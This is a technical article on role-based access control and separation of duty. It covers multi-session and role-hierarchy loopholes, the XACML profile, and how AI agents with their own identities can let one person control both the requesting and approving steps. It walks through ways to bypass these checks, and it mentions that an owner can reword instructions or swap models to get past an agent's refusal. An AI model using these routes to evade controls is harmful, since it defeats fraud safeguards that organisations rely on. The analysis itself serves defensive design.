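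Rules created with `createDsdSet` have a default `n` of 2, which allows one active role from the set. Apache Directory's *Create a Dynamic Separation of Duty (DSD) Set* repeats the standard's condition that a new rule must already be satisfied, but it is unclear how Fortress would test this against open sessions, because the application holds the `Session` object and passes it back with each call. The 2024 Community Over Code presentation *Towards an Attribute Based Role Based Access Control System* lists six session and access functions, none of which closes a session. Apache Directory documents a `deleteSession` function, but for a separate interface to an accelerator inside the OpenLDAP directory server.

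This design suggests that the ordinary interface has no central list of open sessions. If so, `createDsdSet` could not inspect them and `deassignUser` could not close them. A user removed from a role might then be able to keep using it until the application discarded her `Session` object. This would amount to waiting for the session to end, which the standard allows.

On every call during a session, Fortress checks that a role is within the dates and times an administrator has set for it. It applies dynamic rules only at activation, according to Apache Directory's *What ANSI RBAC is*, which recommends them for "strict controls during multi-step approval processes". Ana's laptop order was such a process, and the rule did not stop her from completing both steps. To prevent that, an application built on Fortress would also have to check that the person approving an order did not create it.

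A user can also have permissions that don't come from a role. Apache Directory's *Check Access* describes checking whether an object's access control list includes the user's active roles or her user ID. A permission attached directly to Ana's ID would presumably work whichever roles she had active, and it would not count toward the limit in a static or dynamic separation rule.

A programming error can make even a correctly specified check fail. In a release candidate for version 1.0.0, the dynamic check failed when a role from the rule's set had already passed the test for a previous user. The developers recorded the fault as Apache's *FC 121* and have since fixed it. A company testing its rules with a single account could easily have missed it, so a useful test needs at least two users, one after the other.

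### Why the XACML profile leaves out activation

The standard defines role activation and access checks as separate functions, and a company may run them on separate systems. The standards consortium OASIS publishes XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, for writing access policies. A server that uses XACML decides whether to permit a requested action on an object, which is roughly what `CheckAccess` does.

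OASIS also publishes a profile for writing RBAC policies in XACML, *Core and hierarchical role based access control (RBAC) profile of XACML v2.0* (2005), but it covers only the core and hierarchical components. According to the profile's scope section, as quoted in ORBIT's *OASIS RBAC*, a design page from a wireless research laboratory, the policies assume that all of a subject's roles are already enabled, or active, when the request arrives. They do not cover systems that have to enable roles in response to what the subject is trying to do, and the profile therefore excludes both static and dynamic separation of duty.

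The exclusion makes sense because role assignment and role activation both happen before the XACML server receives a request. A policy author could still write a policy that denies any request listing both Requester and Approver as active. That would block requests from a session with both roles active, provided the requests listed every active role. It would not stop Ana, whose requests at steps 3 and 8 would each list only one role.

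Earlier drafts of the profile included policies for separation of duty, but OASIS's *Core and Hierarchical Role Based Access Control (RBAC) profile of XACML* (2004), a working draft from September of that year, removed them. The scope section of the 2005 version said a future profile might cover systems that enable roles dynamically, but OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Core and Hierarchical Role Based Access Control (RBAC) Profile* (2014) kept the same two components, core and hierarchical RBAC.

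Ten years later, OASIS approved a separate specification for separation of duties, announced in *Two XACML Committee Specifications approved* (2024). It uses obligations, which are instructions that the server returns with its decision and that the enforcing system must carry out. OASIS notes in the abstract that the duties do not have to correspond to roles. A policy could therefore cover two actions on the same purchase order, such as creating it and approving it, whichever roles the user had active at the time.

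## How can a user combine conflicting roles without breaking the dynamic rule?

Ana approved her own request for laptops by dropping the Requester role before she activated Approver. If she opens a second session, she can keep both roles active, one in each session. The standard contradicts itself on whether she may do this. According to clause 5.3.2, dynamic rules constrain the roles a user can activate "within or across a user's sessions", and Annex B.4 repeats the phrase. But the formula in clause 5.3.2 and the functions in clause 6 test each session separately.

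### Two sessions at once

`CreateSession` doesn't limit how many sessions a user can have open. When a user opens a new session, the function checks only the roles she requests for that session, not those active in her other sessions. Suppose Ana still holds both Requester and Approver, and the `order_approval` rule still forbids having them active together.

| Step | Call | Result | Active in `s1` | Active in `s2` |
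|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `CreateSession(Ana, {Requester}, s1)` | Accepted | `{Requester}` | No session |
| 2 | `CreateSession(Ana, {Approver}, s2)` | Accepted | `{Requester}` | `{Approver}` |
| 3 | `CheckAccess(s1, create, purchase_order)` | True | `{Requester}` | `{Approver}` |
| 4 | `CheckAccess(s2, approve, purchase_order)` | True | `{Requester}` | `{Approver}` |
| 5 | `AddActiveRole(Ana, s1, Approver)` | Refused | `{Requester}` | `{Approver}` |

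Both sessions satisfy the rule, since each has only one role from the set. At step 5 the system does not let Ana activate both roles in `s1`, although she can use both by moving between two windows. She never has to drop a role, so a company that records role switches for its auditor would find none.

The safeguard in the standard's cashier example fails for the same reason. A cashier with two sessions can leave her drawer open in one and acknowledge her own corrections as Cashier Supervisor in the other.

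Other passages support each reading. After the cashier example, ANSI concludes that no conflict of interest will arise as long as the same user cannot assume both roles at the same time, a condition that applies to the user regardless of which sessions she has open. Clause 5.1 also describes the permissions available to a user as those of the roles active across all her sessions. But the description of `CreateDsdSet` in clause 6.4.1.1 refers to roles "simultaneously active in the same session", and Annex A.4.1 explains the number `n` in similar terms.

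Researchers have interpreted the scope of the standard's dynamic rule differently. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues, in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, describe it as covering roles active in one or more sessions, while Li, Byun and Bertino describe it as covering a single session.

A vendor can safely follow the single-session reading, because clause 2 defines conformance by the functional specifications in clause 6, which test one session at a time. ANSI never interprets its standards, and the foreword directs questions about interpretation to INCITS. A buyer can try the calls in the table to see what a product does.

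### Counting by session or by user

Ahn and Sandhu (1999) distinguished the two readings before the standard existed. In *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, they called a dynamic rule session-based if it counts each session separately and user-based if it counts all of a user's sessions together. Sandhu later co-wrote the 2001 draft of the standard, so at least one person who worked on it knew the difference.

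Their language has a function `OE`, short for "one element", which picks an arbitrary member of a set. A formula must hold whichever member `OE` picks, so the function does the work of the words "for every". `U` is the set of users, and `CR` is a collection of sets of conflicting roles. A revised version of the language, in Ahn and Sandhu's *Role-Based Authorization Constraints Specification*, expresses the session-based rule like this:

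`|roles(OE(sessions(OE(U)))) ∩ OE(CR)| ≤ 1`

The user-based rule has one `OE` fewer:

`|roles(sessions(OE(U))) ∩ OE(CR)| ≤ 1`

In both formulas, `OE(U)` picks a user and `sessions` returns all her open sessions. The session-based formula then picks one of those sessions, so `roles` returns only the roles active there. The user-based formula skips that step, so `roles` returns every role active in any of her sessions. The limit of one conflicting role corresponds to `n = 2` in the standard. Ana passes the session-based test because she has one conflicting role active in each session, but fails the user-based test because she has two in total.

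In the standard's notation, a user-based rule for any `n` would be:

`for every (rs, n) in DSD and every user u: |(⋃ session_roles(s), over all s in user_sessions(u)) ∩ rs| < n`

The standard already defines `user_sessions(u)`, the list of a user's open sessions, so a developer could add this test to `CreateSession` and `AddActiveRole` without defining new data. The system would then refuse step 2.

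Ahn and Sandhu criticised earlier surveys for leaving out the session-based rule, because RBAC needs it to reproduce two older kinds of policy. Lattice-based access control governs the flow of information between levels such as secret and unclassified, and a Chinese Wall keeps a consultant who has seen one company's files from seeing its competitors'. A session limits what a program running inside it can do, so a session-based rule can stop a single faulty or malicious program from using two conflicting roles together. It can't stop a dishonest employee from using those roles in separate sessions, so a rule against fraud has to apply to each user across all sessions.

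Counting by user requires a central list of open sessions, which some products may not keep. A forgotten session can also block legitimate work. If Ana leaves a Requester session open at her desk, she cannot approve Ben's order from a meeting room until someone closes that session. An AI agent whose subagents each had a session would have this problem far more often.

Ahn and Sandhu's language can also express conflicts that the standard's rules cannot. One of their static rules covers conflicting users, such as members of the same family, and lets at most one of them hold any role from a conflicting set. This would stop the married couple from approving each other's spending requests. They also defined static conflicts between permissions, which catch the error if an administrator mistakenly gives a Requester the power to approve. They suggested that dynamic rules could use conflicting permissions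 too, but did not work out the details.

However, the language cannot represent time, and Ahn and Sandhu say it cannot express rules about history. Even under a user-based rule, Ana can close her Requester session and open an Approver session a minute later.

### Conflicts that outlast a session

"Dynamic separation of duty" once meant something closer to what the purchasing department needs. In their survey of earlier work, Ahn and Sandhu describe it as letting a user carry out conflicting operations as long as they are on different objects. A notation for this that Sandhu published in 1988 required a different user for each step of a transaction, and the system had to keep a history, attached to the object, of who carried out each step. The standard uses the same name for a check that keeps no history.

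Chadwick and colleagues wanted to bring that history back into RBAC. They reject the static rules' assumption that one administrative system controls every role assignment. This fails in what they call a virtual organisation, where several independent bodies give roles to the same people and none knows the full list. They also reject the dynamic rules' assumption that only roles active together can conflict. A user can defeat either check by revealing only some of her roles at each login.

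In one of their examples, a bank doesn't allow a teller to be an auditor. A teller handles cash for most of the year, is promoted to auditor, and then takes part in the annual audit, which covers his time as a teller. He never held both roles at once, so he broke neither a static rule nor a dynamic one.

In another example, a tax office issues refunds in four tasks. A clerk prepares a cheque, two different managers each approve or reject it, a third manager collects their decisions, and a second clerk issues or cancels the cheque. Roles alone cannot ensure that these are five different people, because all the managers share one role and both clerks share another. According to Chadwick and colleagues, a company could enforce the policy with standard RBAC only by inventing a separate role for each task.

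They replace the session with a business context, meaning the piece of work within which duties must stay separate. A business context can last through many sessions, and a user can work in several business contexts during one session. Each context has a name made up of types and values. The symbol `*` makes a rule apply across all values of a type taken together, while `!` makes it apply to each value separately. The bank's rule is:

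`MMER({Teller, Auditor}, 2, "Branch=*, Period=!")`

`MMER` stands for multi-session mutually exclusive roles. The rule forbids a user from activating both roles in the same audit period, even at different branches. If the bank changed `Branch=*` to `Branch=!`, an employee could be a teller in York and an auditor in another city. As in the standard, the number in the rule is how many of the roles a user must activate to violate it.

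A similar rule, `MMEP`, applies to privileges, which is their word for permissions. The purchasing department could use it for orders:

`MMEP({create purchase_order, approve purchase_order}, 2, "Order=!")`

Suppose Ana creates order 417 on Monday and logs out. On Tuesday she opens a session as Approver and tries to approve it. The system finds a record that she has already used one of the two privileges on order 417, so it refuses. She can still approve order 418, which Ben created. This resembles the object-based separation of duty that Nash and Poland proposed, in which a different user must carry out each transaction on an object. A rule can also list the same privilege twice, which is how the tax office stops one manager from approving the same cheque twice.

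The check has to take place whenever a user asks to do something, because neither role assignment nor role activation involves a particular order. In the standard's terms, it would belong in `CheckAccess`. The decision server first applies the ordinary RBAC policy. If that policy permits the request, the server looks for separation rules that cover the business context and compares the request with the user's history there. For this it needs two inputs that `CheckAccess` lacks, the user's identity and the name of the business context. For each request that it grants under such a rule, the server keeps a record of:

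- the user's ID
- the roles she had active
- the operation
- the object she used it on
- the business context
- the date and time of the decision

The server doesn't add refused requests to this history, since they cannot contribute to a later conflict. A policy can name the first and last steps of a process, so that the server starts keeping records at the first and deletes them after the last. If the policy names no last step and the server cannot infer one, an administrator has to delete old records. Chadwick and colleagues consider leftover records a problem for performance but not for security. But deleting records too early would be a security problem, because Ana could then approve order 417.

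At the start of a process, when the server has no records for a context, the published procedure grants the first request without counting the user's active roles. A user with both Teller and Auditor active could therefore have that request granted. An ordinary dynamic rule would prevent this, so it is worth keeping alongside the procedure.

Chadwick and colleagues added these rules to PERMIS, an existing system for managing privileges and making access decisions. Programs could pass the business context with the other details of a request, so the programming interface did not have to change. PERMIS kept the history in memory and wrote it to a secure audit trail, from which it rebuilt the history after a restart. Chadwick and colleagues expected rebuilding to become too slow as the trail grew, and planned to move the history to a database. They had also not yet implemented the command for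 deleting old records. Their implementation shows that a role-based system can enforce such rules, but they report no trial in a working organisation.

The method works only if the server recognises the same user each time. Some single sign-on systems, such as Shibboleth, give a user a different identifier for each session, although an administrator can configure Shibboleth to send a permanent one as well. If two organisations identify Ana by names that are not linked, she can create an order under one and approve it under the other. The server also relies on the application to name the business context correctly. An application that labelled the same order differently at each step, even by accident, would defeat the rule.

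### Senior roles and inherited permissions

With a role hierarchy, a user may be able to combine two conflicting roles without activating either. Li, Byun and Bertino raised this problem in their 2007 critique in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu, who wrote the original proposal for the standard, replied in the same issue with *RBAC Standard Rationale*.

Suppose the purchasing department creates two senior roles. Senior Buyer inherits from Requester, and Budget Holder inherits from Approver. Dana holds both senior roles and activates them in one session. The `order_approval` rule counts only Requester and Approver, and neither is active, so Dana's count is zero. If each senior role lets her use the permissions of the role it inherits from, she can create an order and approve it in the same session.

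Whether this works depends on how a product implements inheritance. Li, Byun and Bertino distinguish user inheritance, permission inheritance and activation inheritance, in which activating a senior role also activates its junior roles. They infer that the standard has only the first two, because it defines `AddActiveRole` to add only the role that the user names. A product built that way would not block Dana.

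But their argument leaves out `CheckAccess`. Clause 6.2.1.2 redefines `CreateSession` and `AddActiveRole` for role hierarchies and leaves the other session functions unchanged, so `CheckAccess` still looks for a permission assigned directly to an active role. The permission to create orders belongs directly to Requester, so with only the senior roles active, `CheckAccess` returns false. Dana has to activate Requester to create the order and Approver to approve it, and the dynamic rule prevents her from having both active.

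| How the product treats inheritance | What happens when Dana activates both senior roles | Can she create and approve in one session without dropping a role? |
|---|---|---|
| `CheckAccess` uses only directly assigned permissions | Only the senior roles become active | No. She needs both junior roles, and the system refuses the second |
| `CheckAccess` also uses inherited permissions | Only the senior roles become active | Yes |
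| A senior role activates its junior roles | Senior Buyer brings in Requester | No. The system refuses Budget Holder because it would bring in Approver |

The first row follows clause 6 literally, but it is an odd kind of inheritance. Clause 5.2 gives a senior role all the permissions of its juniors, and the function `RolePermissions` in clause 6.2.1.4 includes inherited permissions in its result. An administrator could look up Senior Buyer and find the permission to create orders, yet the system would refuse a Senior Buyer who tried to use it. A developer who noticed this might well take it for a bug and change `CheckAccess` to include inherited permissions, which would open the route that Li, Byun and Bertino describe.

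Li, Byun and Bertino point out that the formula in clause 5.2 reverses the two roles. Read literally, it gives junior roles the permissions of their seniors, so it doesn't help that developer.

The approach in the third row is safe only if the developer extends the dynamic check. Annex A.2.2 allows a product to activate inherited roles automatically, but `AddActiveRole` in clause 6.4.2.2 checks only the role named in the call. It must also check every inherited role activated with that role. Li, Byun and Bertino recommend activation inheritance, along with the other two kinds of inheritance, for any product that allows several active roles in a session.

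Another solution appears in the 1999 version of Ahn and Sandhu's language, where dynamic rules use a function called `roles*` that returns the active roles and all the roles they inherit. Dana's count would be two even if neither junior role were active. Under such a rule, nobody could activate a Purchasing Manager role that inherited from both Requester and Approver.

Before their argument about dynamic rules, Li, Byun and Bertino wrote that under activation inheritance alone, a user cannot activate a junior role directly. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that this was incorrect because the standard allows it, and that the rest of the discussion was therefore "moot". They did not directly answer the argument about dynamic rules. The disputed sentence also describes a system without user inheritance, whereas the standard has user inheritance. The route through senior roles doesn't depend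 on that sentence. It works in any product that counts inherited permissions when it checks access but ignores inherited roles when it checks the dynamic rule.

As a remedy, Li, Byun and Bertino proposed letting the meaning of a hierarchy vary with a product's other features, such as sessions and separation rules. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu had a better objection to this. They thought it would confuse practitioners, and that basic concepts should mean the same thing in every model of a family. Annex A.2.2 could also cause confusion, though, because it gives developers a choice.

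A hierarchy can also give a user conflicting permissions through an inheritance that an administrator thinks she has removed. Suppose that while Chloe is away, the administrator makes Requester inherit from Approver. Senior Buyer, which inherits from Requester, now inherits from Approver too. When Chloe returns, the administrator deletes the link between Requester and Approver. Annex A.2.1 lets the product either keep or remove the inheritance that Senior Buyer gained through that link. If the product keeps the inheritance, and `CheckAccess` counts inherited permissions, every Senior Buyer can still approve orders.

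Li, Byun and Bertino proposed that systems record which links an administrator added explicitly and derive the rest from those. In reply, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu suggested delegation as a better way to handle temporary arrangements. They also wrote that the standard keeps implied links after a deletion, but in the 2004 text, Annex A.2.1 leaves the choice open and the formula for `DeleteInheritance` removes them.

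### One role per session

Much of this complexity would disappear if a session could have only one active role. The 2004 standard rules out products that work this way, but Li, Byun and Bertino wanted it to accept them. Their examples included Informix, a database product, and Security-Enhanced Linux. Some cloud services now also issue sessions limited to one active role.

Part of their case is that a product that allows one role at a time is simpler. It needs no separate mechanism to keep two roles out of the same session. It is also easier to review, because an auditor can examine each role's permissions in turn without considering which roles a user might combine. A user who holds ten roles and can activate any selection of them has 1,023 possible combinations, minus any that the dynamic rules forbid.

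Another argument for allowing only one role per session is the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system should refuse whatever nobody has expressly permitted. In the standard, a newly assigned role can be active alongside all of a user's other roles unless an administrator writes a rule against it. With one role per session, a user can combine two roles in a session only if an administrator creates a third role that includes both. If the administrator forgets to act, the user has too little power instead of too much. Dangerous permissions are also easier to notice in a single role, which appears in the list of roles, than in a combination of ordinary roles.

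Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that they had deliberately left out single-role systems after considerable debate. They expected administrators of such systems to create large roles that covered entire jobs, because users would otherwise have to log out and in again many times a day. If users can combine roles, administrators can create small roles for individual tasks, and users can activate only the ones they need. This is a fair point about least privilege, though it relies on users deactivating roles they have finished with.

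They also warned that people might end up with several accounts, one for each role. This matters for separation of duty because both static and dynamic rules treat each account as a separate user. They also objected that some systems allow a user to belong to only one group, whereas RBAC needs a many-to-many relation between users and permissions. This argument is weaker because Li, Byun and Bertino proposed limiting only how many roles a user could have active in a session, not how many she could hold.

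An organisation can get much the same effect from a conforming product by creating a dynamic rule that contains every role and setting `n` to 2. However, `AddRole` doesn't add new roles to existing rules, so the administrator must also run `AddDsdRoleMember` each time she creates a role. If she forgets, users can combine the new role with any other. This is the kind of unsafe default that Li, Byun and Bertino had in mind.

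Limiting each session to one active role would stop Dana from activating two senior roles together, but she could still combine Requester and Approver if a single role inherited from both. The limit also would not affect Ana's two windows, because each already has only one active role.

### Whether every system needs sessions

Li, Byun and Bertino also argued that sessions should be an optional part of the standard. They had in mind enterprise security management products, such as IBM Tivoli and SAM Jupiter, which they regarded as among the most important uses of RBAC. An administrator assigns roles centrally, and the product then creates accounts, group memberships and access lists in each system it manages. Users log in to those systems directly, so the central product never has a session with them and cannot conform to a standard that makes sessions part of the mandatory core.

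Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu considered sessions essential because sessions distinguish RBAC from older group-based systems. Without sessions, all of a user's roles are active all the time, which can violate least privilege. They argued that a central product and its target systems could together meet the standard's requirements. Their example was NIST's Role Control Center, which has no sessions itself but relies on the sessions that users open in the target systems. If enough people wanted it, they were willing for a future revision of the standard to recognise products that always activate every role.

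Their combined arrangement reasonably addresses conformance, but it makes dynamic rules harder to enforce. Suppose Ana creates orders in one target system and approves them in another. Each system opens its own session for her and tracks only the roles active there. The central product records that she holds both roles but not when she uses them. A user-based rule would require every target to report its sessions to a common list. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu list static but not dynamic separation among the features of the Role Control Center. A company with this kind of arrangement may be able to enforce only static rules centrally.

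### The 2012 edition and INCITS 494

Neither article in the 2007 exchange mentioned the words "within or across", so the committee that revised the standard may not have known about that contradiction. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu welcomed the correction of technical errors. They explained that anyone could propose an amendment to INCITS and that the process typically took a few months, while larger revisions needed time for a consensus to develop.

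The scope clause of the 2012 edition, as published by ANSI, mentions neither a change to the dynamic rule nor single-role systems. It still refers to a minimum set of features for all RBAC systems and to constraints on role activation. It does not show whether the committee corrected the contradiction or changed `CheckAccess` to include inherited permissions. Anyone who relies on the current edition for either point should compare its definitions and functions with those in the 2004 edition.

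The more visible change was a companion standard, INCITS 494 (RBAC Policy-Enhanced), published two months after the revised edition. In its summary, ANSI acknowledges criticism that RBAC is hard to set up and too inflexible for organisations that change quickly. It gives the time of day as an example of information that an access decision might need but roles alone cannot supply.

In the companion standard, INCITS 494, constraints that use outside information can apply to users, roles, operations, objects and permissions, whereas a dynamic rule in INCITS 359 applies only to roles. INCITS 494 also has static constraints between permissions, which could address the problem of an administrator giving Requesters the power to approve. It also includes an interface for audit monitoring.

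These features could in principle stop Ana from approving her own order, however many sessions she used. The purchasing system would supply the name of the order's creator, and a constraint would prevent that user from approving it. The summary does not list this as a built-in rule, so an organisation would presumably have to write the policy and connect the purchasing system itself.

The engineering site GlobalSpec marks the 2012 publication of INCITS 494 as inactive, while ANSI's store lists a 2022 reaffirmation as the most recent version. GlobalSpec also marks the 2012 edition of INCITS 359 as inactive, although that standard was reaffirmed in 2022 too, so the label probably refers to the original printing. INCITS 494 is a separate standard from INCITS 359, so a vendor's claim to conform to INCITS 359 doesn't guarantee that the product can use information about who created an order.

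## Whose roles are checked when an AI agent acts?

The standard defines a user as a human being in Clause 4, but states that the concept "can be extended to include machines, networks, or intelligent autonomous agents". The 2004 text does not explain how to extend it.

The standard's functions would mostly work unchanged if an agent were treated as a user. `AddUser` requires only a name that no existing user has, so an administrator can create a user called `order_agent`. `AssignUser` then counts the agent's roles as it would a person's.

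Separation of duty is meant to make fraud require collusion. As long as every user is a different person, a static rule that requires two users also requires two people. If agents can be users, a person and her agent could satisfy the rule, as could two agents that the same person set up, so the rule would no longer ensure that two people are involved.

Suppose the purchasing department has restored its static `own_orders` rule, so nobody may hold both the Requester and Approver roles. Ana is a Requester and Chloe is an Approver. The department now wants agents to order routine supplies and approve small orders.

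### Three ways to identify an agent

| Arrangement | Whose roles `AssignUser` counts | Can Ana get an agent to approve her own order? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has its own identity and roles | The agent's | Yes, if the agent is an Approver and follows her instructions |
| The agent borrows a person's identity | The person's | Not by lending it her identity, since she is not an Approver |
| The agent has its own identity and carries a record of the person | Each one's, separately | It depends on whose roles the system uses for the request |

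If the agent has its own identity, the administrator runs `AssignUser(order_agent, Requester)`, and the system later refuses `AssignUser(order_agent, Approver)`. The static rule therefore works for each agent alone, but it doesn't compare the agent's roles with those of the person instructing it. If the department creates an `approval_agent` with the Approver role, Ana can tell it to approve her laptops without breaking the rule, because she and the agent each hold only one of the two roles.

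Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity service for AI agents, gives each agent its own identity, with an identifier that is unique within the customer's directory. According to Microsoft, a new agent has limited permissions, some of them inherited from a parent object called a blueprint. It can gain more through access packages, which it can request for itself. A permission inherited from a blueprint might not come from a role assignment in the standard's sense. A static rule would then miss it, just as it misses a permission that an administrator adds to a role later.

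Microsoft's documentation also covers what it calls assistive, autonomous and user-like agents. Its FAQ mentions "an agent's user account", so an agent can apparently have a user account as well as an agent identity. If a company treated the two as separate users, it would count their roles separately, and one agent could hold Requester under one and Approver under the other.

An agent might borrow a person's identity by logging in with Ana's password or running inside her account on her computer. The administrator then runs neither `AddUser` nor `AssignUser` for the agent. The system checked the static rule when Ana became a Requester, and the agent has only her permissions, so it can create orders but cannot approve them. Because Ana and her agent count as one user, borrowing her identity keeps the requesting and approving roles apart better than giving the agent its own identity.

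The drawback is that logs often don't show whether the agent or the user made a call, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, NIST objects to people sharing their credentials with agents for the same reason. NIST considers this a particular problem in financial transactions, where a company may need evidence that prevents someone from denying what they did.

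Whose identity an agent uses also matters for separation of duty. If Ana and Chloe both let agents act under their identities, Ana's agent can create an order and Chloe's can approve it. The accounting system will record that two people handled the order, although neither has seen it. An auditor looking for collusion would question Ana and Chloe, who might both truthfully say that they knew nothing about the order.

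South wants explicit delegation to replace this kind of impersonation. The agent keeps its own identity, and its access token has a `sub` field that identifies the person who delegated the authority and an `act` or `azp` field that identifies the agent. An auditor can then see that `approval_agent` approved an order for Ana, rather than just that an Approver did.

The token does not settle whose roles count. `AssignUser` checked Ana when she became a Requester and `approval_agent` when it became an Approver, but never the two together. When the agent makes a request for Ana, a developer could program the system to use any of these combinations:

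| Roles that the system uses | Can the agent create an order for Ana? | Can it approve one for her? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | Yes | No |
| The agent's | No | Yes |
| All the roles that either holds | Yes | Yes |
| Only the roles that both hold | No | No |

Using all the roles that either party holds defeats the static rule. Using only the agent's roles lets Ana create an order herself and have the agent approve it. The other two choices prevent this because the agent can never do more for Ana than she could do herself. OAuth, the standard behind most such tokens, works similarly. South describes it as letting software act for one person with a subset of that person's permissions.

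If every agent that works for Ana has this limit, her agents together cannot exceed her permissions either, so the static rule on Ana covers all of them. This is the best result of the three arrangements, but it holds only while the agents are acting for her. South notes that an agent may alternate between working for a user and working independently with its own credentials. An agent that approves small orders overnight, with nobody logged in, would need its own Approver role, and Ana's static rule would no longer limit it.

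### One owner, two agents

Suppose Ana gives up her Requester role and moves to a job looking after the department's agents. The administrator sets up the two agents with her as their owner.

| Step | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `AddUser(order_agent)` | Accepted |
| 2 | `AddUser(approval_agent)` | Accepted |
| 3 | `AssignUser(order_agent, Requester)` | Accepted |
| 4 | `AssignUser(approval_agent, Approver)` | Accepted |
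| 5 | `AssignUser(approval_agent, Requester)` | Refused |

Every command has the result the standard requires, and no user holds both roles. But Ana writes the instructions for both agents. She can tell `order_agent` to buy laptops from a fake supplier and `approval_agent` to approve any order from that supplier, so she needs no accomplice. A check of her own role assignments would find no conflict, because she no longer holds a purchasing role.

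A stricter rule doesn't help. With `n = 2` across all four purchasing roles, a complete purchase takes at least four users, but Ana could own four agents, one for each role, and still control the entire purchase.

A manager could also tell two human clerks to commit fraud, and static separation of duty has never prevented that. However, each clerk could refuse, report her or keep a copy of the instruction, and would risk prosecution by complying. An AI agent may also refuse an instruction that looks fraudulent, but its owner can reword the instruction or replace the model, and can keep trying without a witness.

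This can go wrong even if Ana is honest. She might give both agents the same outdated price list, so one orders at the wrong price and the other accepts it. An attacker who took over her account would also control both steps. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication, describes a warning that compromised agents with excessive permissions could approve payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs. Neither of Ana's agents has excessive permissions on its own, so reviewing them one at a time would miss the danger.

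Having two owners may not be enough either. In Entra, an agent identity has no credentials of its own and relies on its blueprint to obtain tokens. If both agents share a blueprint, anyone who controls its credentials could presumably obtain tokens for both. To separate the agents, a company therefore has to check who controls the blueprints as well as who owns the agents.

### Counting roles by owner

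The obvious remedy is to count the roles of everything one person controls. Let `controls(p)` be the set of users consisting of the person `p` and every agent whose instructions or credentials she can change. The static rule becomes:

`for every (rs, n) in SSD and every person p: |(⋃ assigned_roles(u), over all u in controls(p)) ∩ rs| < n`

This works like the user-based dynamic rule, but it combines roles across users instead of across sessions. With `own_orders` in force, it would refuse step 4, because Ana would control both a Requester and an Approver. It would also stop Chloe, who is an Approver, from owning `order_agent`.

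The standard has no `controls` function, so a developer would have to supply the data and add the test to `AssignUser`. The test would also have to run whenever someone gained control of an agent. If Ana left and Ben took over one of her agents, he might acquire a conflict without any new role assignment. The same could happen if he joined a team that maintained agents.

Many companies are likely to want a small technical team to maintain all their agents. This arrangement would fail the test if each team member can change any agent, because each would then control every role the agents hold. To have both an ordering agent and an approving agent, the department would have to divide the team in two, with separate passwords and no shared administrator. Otherwise, it would have to leave one of the steps to people.

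The rule would also block harmless combinations. Ana might own one agent that orders printer paper and another that approves only travel bookings. The two could never handle the same purchase, but a static rule includes only role names, so it would treat them as a conflict. To avoid this, the department could create narrower roles, such as Travel Approver, and leave them out of the `own_orders` set. It would then have to make sure that nobody later gave the Travel Approver role permission to approve other orders.

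An agent's owner is also hard to define. In its documentation for Azure in China, Microsoft describes several relationships between people and agents. Owners are technical administrators, who can change settings that a sponsor cannot. Sponsors are the people or groups accountable for an agent, and managers can request access packages for the agents that report to them. Each agent needs at least one sponsor, while owners are optional.

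The department would overlook agents without owners if it counted only owners, and counting only sponsors would miss a technician who could reconfigure both agents but was accountable for neither. An owner can also be a service principal, an identity belonging to software, so someone would have to find out who controls that software. Sponsors can be groups, and the department would need to decide whether a conflict within a group counts against every member.

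Checking the roles of everyone who can change what an agent does is the safest choice, but it also blocks the most assignments. It still leaves out people who only use the agent. If `approval_agent` accepts requests from any employee, a persuasive Requester might get her own order approved without owning the agent. Counting every such employee would make the agent impossible to deploy, so the system has to check the origin of each order instead.

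### What current guidance covers

Some of the necessary data already exists. Microsoft provides programming interfaces for assigning and managing an agent's owner and sponsor. South describes a draft extension to SCIM, a protocol that companies use to create and remove accounts across many systems. The extension would give agents their own type of record, including their owners and group memberships. A company could use either source to calculate `controls(p)`, at least approximately.

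South does not discuss separation of duty and mentions role-based access control only as one of several standard authorisation models. The closest topic in the paper is an agent that works for a team whose members have different permissions. South says no popular protocol supports such agents. In one example, a chief financial officer's agent discloses salaries in a group chat, which is a failure of confidentiality rather than of divided authority.

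NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to link an agent's identity to a human's and how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf. They list standards the project might use, including OAuth, SCIM and Next Generation Access Control, which represents policies as a graph of users, objects and attributes. Next Generation Access Control might suit a rule about owners, since an owner could be one of the attributes. But neither the paper nor NIST's later blog post mentions separation of duty.

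The concept paper was open for comment from February 5 to April 2, 2026, and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference talk abstract *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, so someone could still propose a rule about common ownership.

The guidance largely agrees that agents should have their own identities. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. The recommendations that Enterprise Security Tech reports also treat every agent as a distinct identity. This is sound advice for auditing, but it can weaken the static rule because `AssignUser` counts each new identity as a separate user. The link to the operator doesn't affect that count unless a developer writes a rule that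 uses it.

A buyer can test this in any product, including Entra, with one person and two agents that the person owns. The buyer gives each agent one of two conflicting roles and checks whether the system blocks or flags the assignment, then repeats the test with one role assigned to the owner and the other to an agent.

### Two agents and two people

Even if different people own the two agents, the second agent may be a poor check on the first. Both might run on the same language model, read the same documents and overlook the same things.

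The value of a second check depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose two agents each overlook 5 per cent of faulty orders. If their errors were independent, only 0.25 per cent of faulty orders would get past both. If they always overlooked the same orders, the figure would remain 5 per cent because the second agent would catch nothing the first had missed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) draws mainly on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One contains the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other those of 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

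| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer, average over pairs | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

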